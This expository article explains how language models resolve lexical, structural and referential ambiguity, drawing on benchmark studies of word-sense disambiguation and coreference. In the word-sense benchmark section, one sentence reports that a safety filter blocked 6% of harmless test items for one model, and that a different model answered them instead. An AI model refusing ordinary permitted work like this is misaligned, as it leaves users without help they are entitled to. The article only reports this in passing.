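# How language models handle ambiguous words and references in prompts

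## Kinds of ambiguity in a prompt

A prompt, the text a person gives a language model, is ambiguous when its wording and context leave more than one plausible meaning. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) uses the running example of a user who writes "The man in the suit walked into the bank" and then asks "Did he go there to make a deposit?" The bank may be a financial institution or the side of a river, and the man may be a customer or a robber. The answer may well be yes if he is a customer at a financial institution, but it is no if he is a robber or is on a riverbank.

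Lee and colleagues call "the man in the suit" and "the bank" ambiguous spans, meaning continuous stretches of words that each form a small, coherent unit with several plausible interpretations. A clarification is information that fixes the intended reading of a span. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires the clarified question to have a single answer and to remain the question the user asked. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" does not specify the adaptation. Adding "the 1967 animated film" meets both conditions. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film meets only the first, because the user asked about the snake.

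Only plausible readings matter here, because grammar permits far more readings than anyone considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could mean that the same person is in every accident, but nobody takes it that way.

### Words with several senses

"Bank" is an example of lexical ambiguity, in which a word has more than one sense, or distinct meaning. Linguists call this homonymy when the senses are unrelated, as with "bat", which can mean a flying mammal or a club for hitting a ball. When the senses are related, they call it polysemy. For example, "study" can mean the activity of studying something or the report that came out of it. Polysemy is much more common, according to *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), and most words have it to some degree.

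Homonymy and polysemy can be hard to tell apart. *RAW-C* (2021), a collection of 112 ambiguous English words placed in sentences, describes two common tests: whether the meanings share a historical origin, and whether they are related as concepts. The tests can give different results because meanings with a common origin can drift apart. The two meanings of "bank" seem to go back to the same Germanic root, though few English speakers would connect a riverbank with a loan. The collection therefore relies on two dictionaries. "Bat" has separate entries for the animal and the club, so it counts as a homonym, while "lamb" has one entry for both the animal and the meat, so it counts as polysemous. This gives 38 homonyms and 74 polysemous words, although neither dictionary distinguished the two meanings for three of the words.

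People disagree about how many senses a word has. Wasow, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, notes that people usually discuss "bank" as if it had exactly two meanings, while Dictionary.com lists 30, many of them so close that they could be subcases of one another (a bank that stores money, a bank that stores blood). *I don't believe in word senses* points out that research on word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing the sense a word has in a given context, mostly takes the dictionary's list for granted. Yet theorists have offered various reasons to think that no such fixed list exists. Lists of senses are still useful, but their compilers choose how finely to divide a word's meanings.

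### Referents and sentence structure

Referential ambiguity occurs when it is unclear which person, thing or earlier phrase an expression refers to (its referent). For example, a reader may understand the word "man" but not know which man "the man" refers to.

Pronouns are the familiar source of ambiguity. In "My sister told her manager that she had won the award. Write her a card", the card could be for the sister or the manager. Descriptions are also ambiguous when they fit more than one thing. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied conversations from the block-building game Minecraft in which one player, the architect, tells another, the builder, what to make. In one instruction about placing blocks, the architect referred to "the previous one", which could have meant more than one earlier structure. The builder guessed, built the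 wrong thing, and was told "not the one you just placed".

A name is ambiguous when two people share it. *AmbigQA*, a dataset by Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), includes the search question "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" Two American football players have that name. Clay Matthews Jr. has 69.5 sacks (tackles of the quarterback), and Clay Matthews III has 91.5.

Ellipsis is the omission of words that the listener can supply, leaving a gap where a pronoun or name would otherwise be. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How many do I have?" If the user has just asked what a segment is, the question is probably about segments, but without that earlier turn it could be about anything. Ellipsis can be ambiguous even when the earlier words are present. For example, "John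 loves his mother and Bill does too" does not make clear whose mother Bill loves.

Structural ambiguity comes from the way words group together, and it can occur even when every word is clear. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of a database request, "Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", in which the contract type may apply to both professions or only to the editors. "What activities does each gym offer?" can be a request for a separate list per gym or for the activities that all the gyms share. People rarely notice how much structural ambiguity there is. Wasow mentions an early parsing program that found 455 grammatical structures for one request to list product sales.

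### Vagueness and missing information

A vague word has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. "Bald" is vague but not ambiguous, since some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. "Bat" is ambiguous because it can mean an animal or a club, and neither meaning is vague. The distinction is harder to draw when a word's senses are related, and Wasow offers the noun "mark" as a difficult case. A mark can be a visible trace, such as a stain or a cut, or a symbol put there to show ownership, such as a trademark. Wasow leaves open whether these are two meanings or one meaning general enough to cover both. The question would come up in practice if a user asked a model to remove the marks from a scanned photograph, meaning only the scratches, and the model also removed the photographer's watermark.

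Underspecification is missing information that leaves several answers or actions consistent with a request, even if every word is clear. Somebody with three sisters who plans to visit "one of my sisters" hasn't specified which, but the phrase has only one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder example, an order of filet mignon. A diner who gets the meat raw will complain, "that's not what I meant", but the same person won't complain about getting it raw at a butcher's counter. "Filet mignon" covers the meat in either state, so it has one meaning even though it seems to have two. "Man" likewise covers both robbers and customers, so a strict linguist might classify that half of the man-and-bank prompt as underspecification. Calling it referential ambiguity is also defensible, because "the man" is supposed to pick out one particular man, and the listener can't tell which.

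The distinctions between these kinds of ambiguity matter because they affect what can be done about an unclear request. If a model can't tell which sense of "bank" the user means, it can name both and ask. *LHAW* (2026), which deals with long tasks for AI agents (models that carry out work with tools), distinguishes semantic ambiguity, where a request has several interpretations, each with its own complete answer, from underspecification, where the request leaves out something critical and nobody can solve the task without obtaining it. For some questions, no useful list of interpretations exists. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) finds that the only sensible clarifying question for "Who won?" with no context is a general request for more detail. The same paper also cautions that a question with endless acceptable answers, such as "Suggest a name for my cat", can still be unambiguous.

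Ambiguities about a user's preferences are the hardest to list. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, discuss a request to rate essays for "originality". The word might mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure, and a dictionary can't show which one the user wants. They argue that the user may not have a finished meaning in mind. People often discover which distinctions matter to them only after they see actual essays rated, and then they change their minds.

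*AM-Bench* (2026) compares how agents perform on fully specified tasks and on versions where some information is ambiguous or missing, and finds that missing information reduces success more. Averaged over the ambiguous and missing-information versions, an unclear goal lowered the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. An unclear constraint lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Unclear constraints seem more worrying, since the user gets finished work that breaks a rule and may have no reason to check it.

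Researchers don't agree on how to sort these cases. Tanjim and colleagues found the question "Real name of gwen stacy in amazing spiderman?" in two earlier classifications. One treats it as lacking some element of context, and the other as a gap between what the question literally means and what the user probably wanted. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, sort search queries by whether the remedy is to settle an interpretation, narrow the query, or broaden it (somebody who searches for "mirror effect in small room" may want interior design tips). So two studies of "ambiguous" questions may cover rather different sets of questions.

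### Why people leave ambiguity in place

The philosopher Paul Grice included "Avoid ambiguity" among his maxims of conversation, and speakers break it all the time. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that they are right to. Their argument uses entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a probability distribution is. If M is the meaning that a speaker intends, its entropy is

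H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

where the sum runs over the possible meanings m. The result is zero when one meaning is certain, and one bit when two meanings are equally likely. Let C stand for the context, which includes the topic, the surroundings and whatever both people already know. If C carries any information about the meaning, then on average

H[M | C] < H[M]

so less uncertainty remains once the listener takes the context into account. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the two senses of "bank" are equally likely when the word comes out of nowhere. That is one bit of uncertainty. If a conversation about canoeing makes the riverside sense 95% likely, about 0.29 bits remain. A speaker who supplied the full bit anyway would be spending effort on something the listener mostly knows. Efficient language therefore carries only what the context doesn't, and it looks ambiguous to anyone who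 reads it without the context.

Their second argument is that using the same word for several meanings saves effort, because there are only so many short, common, easily pronounced words. Pronouns similarly are easier to say but less clear. The military alphabet (Alpha, Bravo, Charlie) does the opposite, using longer names to distinguish letters that are easy to mishear.

The argument about context assumes that speaker and listener have similar knowledge and are similarly good at using it. Both arguments assume that working out the meaning takes little effort. These assumptions are often true between colleagues, but they are less safe with a language model, which has only the text and files it receives and may lack context the user is relying on.

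Much of the ambiguity in real conversation is harmless. Madge and colleagues observe that when a Minecraft player says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" covers, because there is nothing left to correct. Tang and colleagues note that people write vague or ambiguous search queries for reasons including the effort of typing and not yet knowing what they are looking for. *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* describes speakers and listeners as sharing the work, with the speaker being brief and the listener inferring some of the meaning. It adds that people also give unnecessary detail, such as an object's color when nobody needs it.

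Efficiency can't be the whole explanation, though, because people leave ambiguity in place even where the context can't resolve it. Wasow reports experiments by Victor Ferreira and colleagues in which one participant described a picture so that another could find it. Speakers added a distinguishing word 99% of the time when the display showed two animal bats of different sizes, but only about 60% of the time when it showed an animal bat and a baseball bat. They appear to overlook a word's second sense more easily than a difference in size. Wasow also gave more than 100 students a riddle about a boat full of people that passes under a bridge, after which "there's not a single person" on it. Only one student worked out that everybody aboard was married.

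### How common ambiguity is in real questions

The best-known estimate for questions comes from *AmbigQA*. Min and colleagues began with questions that people had typed into Google and that had an answer in Wikipedia. In February and March 2020 they paid crowdworkers to look for other answers. In the first stage, a worker searched English Wikipedia and wrote down every plausible answer to a question. If there were several, the worker also rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that each version had only that answer. In the second stage, another worker checked the results and accepted, corrected or merged them. Development and test questions went to two first-stage workers and a checker, while training questions went to one worker and were not checked.

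The finished dataset has 14,042 questions. More than half of the development and test questions had several valid answers (51% and 56%). The figure for training questions was 47%, probably because a single worker missed some answers. Min and colleagues also sorted 100 development questions by type. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several types.

| Type | Share | Example | What is unclear |
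|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 39% | In which season do two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* marry? | The informal wedding or the legal one |
| Property | 27% | How many episodes does a season have? | Whether a bonus episode counts |
| Entity | 23% | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have? | Which player |
| Answer type | 16% | Who sings a certain song? | The group or its lead singer |
| Time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | Which season is "new" |
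| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Which of the two offices |

None of these types concerns the dictionary senses of a word. Several look more like underspecification than ambiguity in the linguist's sense, so the study does not show that half of all questions contain an ambiguous word. The ambiguity is also easy to miss. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on November 4, 2001 and reached cinemas on November 16, but a reader who doesn't know this may think the question of when it came out has only one answer.

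This makes the count depend on how hard somebody looks. When Min and colleagues compared the answer lists of two first-stage workers, the lists scored 60.8 on a scale where 100 means identical. The test set has a disproportionate number of difficult questions, which raises the "over half" figure, but workers could skip questions that were too ambiguous, which lowers it. The questions are also isolated search queries, whereas a prompt in the middle of a long conversation has more context to settle its meaning. Over half is roughly the share of questions that a patient researcher using an encyclopedia would find ambiguous, and an ordinary user would probably feel misunderstood on a good deal fewer.

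### How a language model produces text

A person who hears "bank" may at least sometimes stop and decide which kind is meant. A language model normally has no separate step for this. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The written word "bank" produces the same tokens whichever sense the user has in mind. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given everything before it:

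P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

A reader can therefore often tell how a model interpreted a prompt only from what it writes next. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) reports 300 continuations of the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset" by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model. In one, armed men lead the narrators inside the bank and take control. In another, the narrators paddle up to the bank in kayaks. A third opens with purple clouds and a man who welcomes them to a village, and its first lines fit either sense. The continuations differ because the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

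A model can write "I assume you mean a riverbank" before it answers. It generates that sentence token by token, like any other, and the sentence then becomes part of the text that determines the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

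## How a model settles the sense of a word

After splitting a prompt into tokens, a language model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019). The vectors come from a fixed table, so a word starts with the same vector whichever sense it has, apart from some information about its position in the text. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "current", which can refer to electricity, a type of bank account or the movement of the sea. If the vectors for these three uses later differ in other ways, the surrounding words must be the reason.

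Older systems such as word2vec had only a fixed table with one vector per word. The vector for a word with several senses blended them all, and the most common sense in the training text influenced it most.

### How context changes a word's vector

A modern language model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention step that adds information from other tokens. Leaving out some details, the step changes the vector xᵢ of the token at position i to

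xᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions j. The vector vⱼ holds information that the model takes from token j, and the weight aᵢⱼ determines how much of it to add. The weights are positive and add up to one. The model calculates them from the vectors themselves, in a way it learned during training. In "We paddled the canoe to the bank", for example, "canoe" might get a weight of 0.4 and "the" a weight of 0.05, so "canoe" would affect the vector for "bank" much more.

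The rest of the layer processes each vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps with the updated vectors. After several layers, "bank" has one vector in the canoe prompt and a different one in a prompt about loans. Researchers call these contextual word vectors.

The sum leaves out later positions because most chat models process text from left to right. In "The bank was steep and muddy", the vector for "bank" can draw only on "The" and "bank", so it would be the same if the sentence were "The bank was closed on Sunday". The words "steep" and "muddy" can still affect the answer, because their vectors and those of all later tokens draw on "bank". The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the vector of the last token so far, which can combine everything in the prompt. It can therefore answer a question about the muddy bank correctly even though its vector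 for "bank" doesn't settle the word's sense. Some models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, use the words on both sides.

### Where in the network senses separate

Cosine distance measures how much two vectors differ in direction, and is 0 when they point the same way. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured it for homonyms, using pairs of sentences with the same word in two senses. They tested GPT-2 Small, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The figures below are averages for GPT-2 Small and medians for the other two.

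| Model | Number of layers | Distance in early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partway back together. Scott and colleagues also converted the vectors at each layer into predictions of the next token. These predictions kept diverging and differed most in the late layers. The late vectors apparently still distinguish the two senses, but cosine distance partly misses the difference. This could be a problem for search software that compares texts by the distance between their late-layer vectors.

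To test whether the vectors affect the output, Scott and colleagues copied the ambiguous word's vector from one sentence into the other partway through the calculation. They checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. For homonyms, 23% to 34% matched when the vector was copied in the early layers, and 95% to 97% when it was copied in the late ones.

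These results are tentative. The swapping experiment needed pairs of sentences with the word in the same position, and in the published example the two sentences are identical up to and including the ambiguous word. A left-to-right model gives the word the same vector in both, so a swap should have no effect. The distance measurements may reflect more than the word's sense, because two sentences that use a word in different senses also differ in their other words. As a control, Scott and colleagues reordered sentences ("a cat chases a mouse", "a mouse chases a cat") and found much smaller distances. A more informative control would compare two unrelated sentences that use the word in the same sense.

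Other studies also find that an earlier layer can be a better place to look for a word's sense than the last one, but they disagree about which layer is best. Marques and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama 2 in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32. Scott and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which the best layer depended on the model family.

### Choosing from a dictionary's list

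Word sense disambiguation tasks can test whether a model finds the right sense of a word. The model receives a text with one word marked and a list of that word's possible senses, usually from WordNet, a large database of English words and their meanings. The model picks a sense, and a program compares its choice with the human annotators' label.

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, report results for 57 models, including runs from June and July 2026. Their main prompt gives the sentence with the target word marked, the five sentences before it and the one after it, then a numbered list of senses with definitions, synonyms and examples. The model answers with a number. WordNet lists the most common sense first, and a program that always picks it scores 61.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable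 5 at 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.9%, but the differences among the three are not statistically significant. (A safety filter blocked 6% of the items for Claude Fable 5, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead.) Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, reached 93.4%. Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 Mini scored 64.0%, barely better than always picking the first sense.

When models score this high, mistakes in the labels start to matter. Philippov and colleagues began with 4,917 items from a benchmark that other researchers had already corrected in 2022. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged the 363 items on which at least six variants gave an answer that differed from the label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these items independently, without knowing the existing label or the models' answers. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became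 the label, which changed 211 labels. Philippov and colleagues removed another 56 items, 27 because at least two lexicographers found no suitable answer and 29 because all three disagreed.

One of the changed labels was for "study" in the sentence "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." The old label was "a detailed critical inspection", meaning the activity. All three lexicographers chose "a written document describing the findings". The sentence allows both senses, since an activity or a document can focus on a microbe. But the next sentence mentions speculation about what "the report" would disclose, which makes it clear that the study is a document. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini also chose the document sense, and were marked wrong under the old label.

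The corrections raised GPT-5.5's score from 91.8% to 95.6% without any change in its answers. They changed the marking of 190 answers from wrong to right, and of only 5 from right to wrong. This could be circular, because GPT-5.5 helped select the items for review. But Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection, and its score rose by 3.3 points, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8, so the corrections can't just reflect one model's tendencies.

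They could still reflect habits that the leading models share. In a sentence about a "negotiation text", all three lexicographers took "negotiation" to mean the activity of negotiating, while all three models chose the sense of a discussion intended to produce an agreement. The lexicographers could catch this mistake because the item was among the 363. If a label has the same mistake the models make, nothing flags it, and the models' wrong answer is marked correct.

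Models have improved quickly. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.5 on 400 items from the 2022 version of the benchmark, while a human expert scored 91.25. GPT-5.5 scored 91.8% on the 2022 labels, about level with the expert, although the expert answered only a sample of the items. GPT-5.5's 95.6% isn't comparable with the expert's score, which was based on the uncorrected labels.

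### How finely to divide a word's meanings

The lexicographers often disagreed with one another. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 reviewed items. A common measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of reviewers who agree, averaged over the items, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here P was about 54% and Pₑ was very small, which gives a kappa of 0.537. The items were difficult, so agreement on ordinary text is probably much higher.

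Many of the disagreements concern distinctions that a reader might not notice. For example, one newspaper sentence quotes a scientist with the words "says Ray White". WordNet has separate senses of "say" for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and stating it as an opinion. The lexicographers disagreed over which sense applied because the text doesn't show whether White spoke or wrote. They also disagreed over "evidence" in a report of a court ruling, which could have its legal or everyday sense.

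Philippov and colleagues then merged closely related senses and scored the same choices again. The lexicographers now agreed unanimously on 63.1% of the items, kappa rose to 0.740, and the models' scores also rose. The hard items in this table are the 307 that remained after the review.

| Model | All items, WordNet senses | Hard items, WordNet senses | Hard items, merged senses |
|---|---|---|---|
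| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 64.8% | 86.6% |

Merging senses can turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse, so Philippov and colleagues also merged senses at random, into groups of the same sizes. This raised the models' scores on the hard items by 9 to 10 points, compared with 19 to 22 points for the real grouping. The real grouping comes from Glite, a company that makes a dictionary for language learners and employs most of the researchers. Three public groupings gave smaller improvements, with average scores of 78% to 81%.

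On the hard items, the leading models agreed with the lexicographers less than the lexicographers agreed with one another when using WordNet's senses, but not significantly less when those senses were merged. So some of the remaining errors seem to come from how finely WordNet divides meanings, and a model that gets the broad meaning right will often serve the user just as well.

The right level of detail depends on what the user wants. WordNet distinguishes a week that starts on Sunday from any period of seven days, and the lexicographers changed a label from the first sense to the second. The distinction matters when a manager asks for "sales in the past week", because the total will depend on which sense the model uses, though it may seem too fine for a newspaper article.

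### What a high score leaves out

Picking a sense from a list is easier than interpreting a word in an ordinary prompt. The test specifies which word to examine and lists every candidate sense, so the model doesn't have to detect the ambiguity or generate the possible meanings. Philippov and colleagues therefore describe their scores as upper bounds on what the same models would achieve without the list.

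The text also usually contains enough information to settle the sense. A shorter prompt, with only the sentence and less detail about each sense, lowered GPT-5.5's score from 95.2% to 94.2% at the same reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.4 points. The test no longer includes items on which the lexicographers couldn't agree, so it can't show what a model does when the context leaves two senses open.

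The models' scores depended little on the order of the list. Philippov and colleagues repeated the test with five models and shuffled the senses, so that the most common one no longer came first. Always picking the first sense then scored only 25.2%, but the models' scores fell by just 0.23 points on average.

A list can also lack the sense that the writer intended. In one removed item, the writer wished political leaders were "mute", meaning that they would choose to keep quiet, but WordNet's only sense of the word was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. Another removed item mentioned the "input field" on a web page, and WordNet had no suitable sense of "input". A model that answers freely isn't limited by such gaps, so in this respect the test may be less realistic but no easier.

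### Judging whether two uses match

Another test, Word-in-Context, provides no list of senses. The model gets two sentences that contain the same word and has to say whether the word has the same meaning in both. It must decide for itself how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, give the example of "club". The human label for two uses is "same" because both refer to an organized group. A model answered that they differ, since one was a social or sporting club and the other an administrative body.

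Zhou and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families, all released between 2023 and early 2025, on a task where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. When the models had to answer without explaining themselves, adding a list of senses raised their average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0% for broad senses and from 67.7% to 71.9% for WordNet's finer ones. But when Mistral 7B also had to explain its answer, the list lowered its accuracy on broad senses from 73.0% to 61.5%.

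The list could help by showing how finely to divide the meanings and by giving definitions that the model might not otherwise consider. How finely the meanings are divided does seem to matter. Without a list, asking the model to explain first raised accuracy on broad senses from 74.9% to 78.5% but slightly lowered it on fine ones, from 67.7% to 66.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model that explains itself focuses on small differences between the sentences and treats them as differences in meaning. Their human evaluation also found that many apparent errors came from unclear labels or from models dividing senses differently than the annotators did.

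This could affect ordinary requests. If a user asks whether two contracts use "delivery" in the same sense, the model may answer no because one is about furniture and the other about software, when the user only wanted to know whether both mean handing over the goods. If the user said which differences matter, the model would have some of the information that the list provides in the test.

### When more than one sense is plausible

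Both tests assume a single right answer, but a 2026 task from SemEval, a series of shared tests for language software, does not. Its organizers point out that ambiguity, missing information and personal opinion affect which senses people find plausible. The task uses five-sentence stories with a homonym in the fourth sentence, although some versions leave out the ending. At least five people rate how plausible a given sense of the homonym is on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model has to predict their average rating.

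In one story, a man who has been saving money for an anniversary tells his girlfriend that he will give her a ring. This could mean a phone call, but the story's last sentence mentions a piece of jewelry. Human raters gave the sense "a characteristic sound" for "ring" the lowest possible score.

Wu, Markchom and Liang (2026), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, compared several models using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the stories in the same order as the human raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4o reached 0.731 and the newer GPT-5.2 reached 0.717, which isn't a significant difference. The prompt mattered more. GPT-5.2 scored 0.717 with a prompt that told it to judge the beginning, the ambiguous sentence and the ending separately and gave rules for combining them, but only 0.635 with a prompt based on five example ratings. A model may therefore have the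 information it needs to judge a sense and still not use it well.

Some errors were large. In one story that used "shelved" about a library, people rated the sense "hold back to a later time" 1.4 on average, while the model rated it 5. More often, the model had difficulty with stories that neither clearly confirmed nor clearly contradicted a sense. With the example-based prompt, GPT-5.2 missed the human average by about 0.93 points when that average was between 3.5 and 4.5, and by about 0.69 points near the ends of the scale. This was partly because the prompt allowed only whole numbers.

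Both Wu and colleagues and Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues (2026), in *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, found that stories that divide the human raters are also harder for models. The second team tried combining several models to imitate a group of raters, but GPT-4o alone, given a few similar stories as examples, did better, with a correlation of 0.755 against 0.724 for the best combination. An average rating of 3 can mean that all the raters found the sense somewhat plausible, or that half were sure of it and half rejected it. Someone writing a prompt would want to know about the second case, because it means that two readers could confidently take the same words differently.

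### Questions without context

A question such as "What is a bat?" has no context to show which sense is meant, so a model could describe the animal, the club or both. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) tested how five models define such words, using 164 English nouns. The models were DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-30B A3B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for each definition in three ways. An answer counted as complete if it gave all of the word's main meanings, mentioned that there were others, or asked which context the user had in mind. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the five models.

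| Prompt | Answers with several meanings | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the definition of 'bat'?" | 90–97% | 69–84% |
| The same question, "in simple language" | 61–82% | 22–44% |
| "Explain 'bat' like I am 5 years old." | 9–33% | 1–16% |

Models usually give more than one meaning of an ambiguous word when they get a plain question. They give just one mainly when the user asks for an explanation suitable for a small child. For example, when GPT-4o mini simplified its definition of "bat", it mentioned only the animal. Incomplete answers tended to include the more common meanings.

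The models could give more meanings than they did by default. When Ellinger and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that some words have more than one meaning, 30% to 59% of the answers for five-year-olds were complete. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 116 pairs of better and worse answers also raised its share of complete answers in simple language from 50% to 76% on words that weren't in the training data.

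GPT-4o mini did most of the grading, but it agreed with a human grader 93% of the time on whether an answer gave one meaning or several, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between prompts. It is more debatable whether a short answer is a bad one. A parent usually knows whether a child asking about bats is holding a picture book or standing on a baseball field, and so might describe only the animal. The model lacks that context, and a language learner who asks for simple words may have met "bat" in a sports report. Ellinger and colleagues argue that even a simple answer should at least mention that other meanings exist, which takes only a few words.

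### Rare senses

A model that prefers the most common sense of a word is usually right, but it makes mistakes when the writer means something else. In *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) note that "bank" in everyday use mostly means a financial institution or the side of a river. Its rarer senses include the slope of a road in a bend and, as a verb, tilting an aircraft.

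Researchers trained eight small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), on a dataset with many less common words. One method taught the models to reason from the nearby words most closely related to the ambiguous one. In a sentence about putting a bat back into a player's bag after a match, the words "match", "player" and "bag" suggest that "bat" means sports equipment rather than the animal or, in old slang, an old woman. The best of these small models did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger OpenAI model from 2023 that had no special training for the task.

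Some of the preference for common senses comes from human annotators. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, a long-used training collection of about 226,000 labeled words. The share of words labeled with WordNet's first sense fell from 73.7% to 68.1%. They retrained three older disambiguation systems on the new labels and tested them against human labels that GPT-5.5 had no part in. The systems improved by 12 to 18 points on words where the first sense was wrong, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points where it was right. The original annotators had apparently chosen the most common sense too readily, and the systems had learned to do the same.

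In a 2026 overview that Marques and colleagues cite, Navigli reports that language models still fail persistently on infrequent senses. The results of Philippov and colleagues limit how often this can happen with the best models, at least when the models are given a list of senses. The first sense on WordNet's list is wrong for 38.4% of the items in their test, and GPT-5.5 gets 4.4% of all items wrong. Even if all its errors fell on items where the first sense was wrong, it would still get about 89% of those items right. But the second sense on the list can also be quite common, so this doesn't establish how well the model handles a rare one.

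## How a model settles what a pronoun or description refers to

A dictionary can list the senses of "bank", but "she" could refer to almost any woman or girl, so its referent has to come from the rest of the prompt or the situation. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person or thing, and finding these links is called coreference resolution. For example, "Anna" and "she" corefer in this passage from *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025): "Anna looked out the window. She saw that the rain had stopped."

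### Cues that narrow the candidates

Suppose a prompt includes the sentence "Laura emailed Nina about the printers that Tom had ordered, because she needed a copy of the invoice." In principle, "she" could refer to Laura, Nina, the printers or Tom.

| Cue | What it suggests here |
|---|---|
| Number | "She" is singular, which rules out the printers. |
| Gender | Tom is usually a man's name, which leaves Laura and Nina. |
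| Order of mention | Laura comes first, which favors her, but Nina is closer to the pronoun. |
| Grammatical role | Laura is the subject, and readers of English often expect the next subject to be the same person. |
| The verb | People usually email somebody because they want something, which favors Laura. |
| World knowledge | Somebody who needs an invoice asks another person for it, so "she" is almost certainly Laura. |

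If the sentence ended "because she keeps the invoices", "she" would refer to Nina, even though the number, gender, order and grammatical roles haven't changed. If it ended "because she was going on vacation", "she" could refer to either woman.

Some verbs create a strong expectation about who caused the event, which psychologists call implicit causality. Most people expect "Laura frightened Nina because she..." to continue with something about Laura, and "Laura admired Nina because she..." to continue with something about Nina. Language models show this effect less reliably. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) reports that every model tested, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama and Qwen families, followed the verb's bias with at least one way of asking the question, but the strength of the effect varied with the model and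 the prompt.

Even number isn't fully reliable, because "they" can refer to one person. In "our lawyer and their trainees", "their" probably means the lawyer's.

### How a model links a pronoun to an earlier phrase

The attention steps that add information from "canoe" to the vector for "bank" can also add information from "Laura" to the vector for "she", so a language model doesn't need a separate rule for each cue. Each step has several heads that calculate their own weights in parallel, so one head can specialize in a particular kind of link.

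In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in choosing between a singular and a plural pronoun, in models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They wrote 300 unfinished sentences like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where the next word could be "them" or "her". Another 300 had a bike in place of the sister, which makes "them" odd because people don't usually wave at bikes. They then ran the model on a sentence with the sister, but replaced one head's output with its output from the matching sentence with the bike. If "them" became less likely, that head had contributed to the choice.

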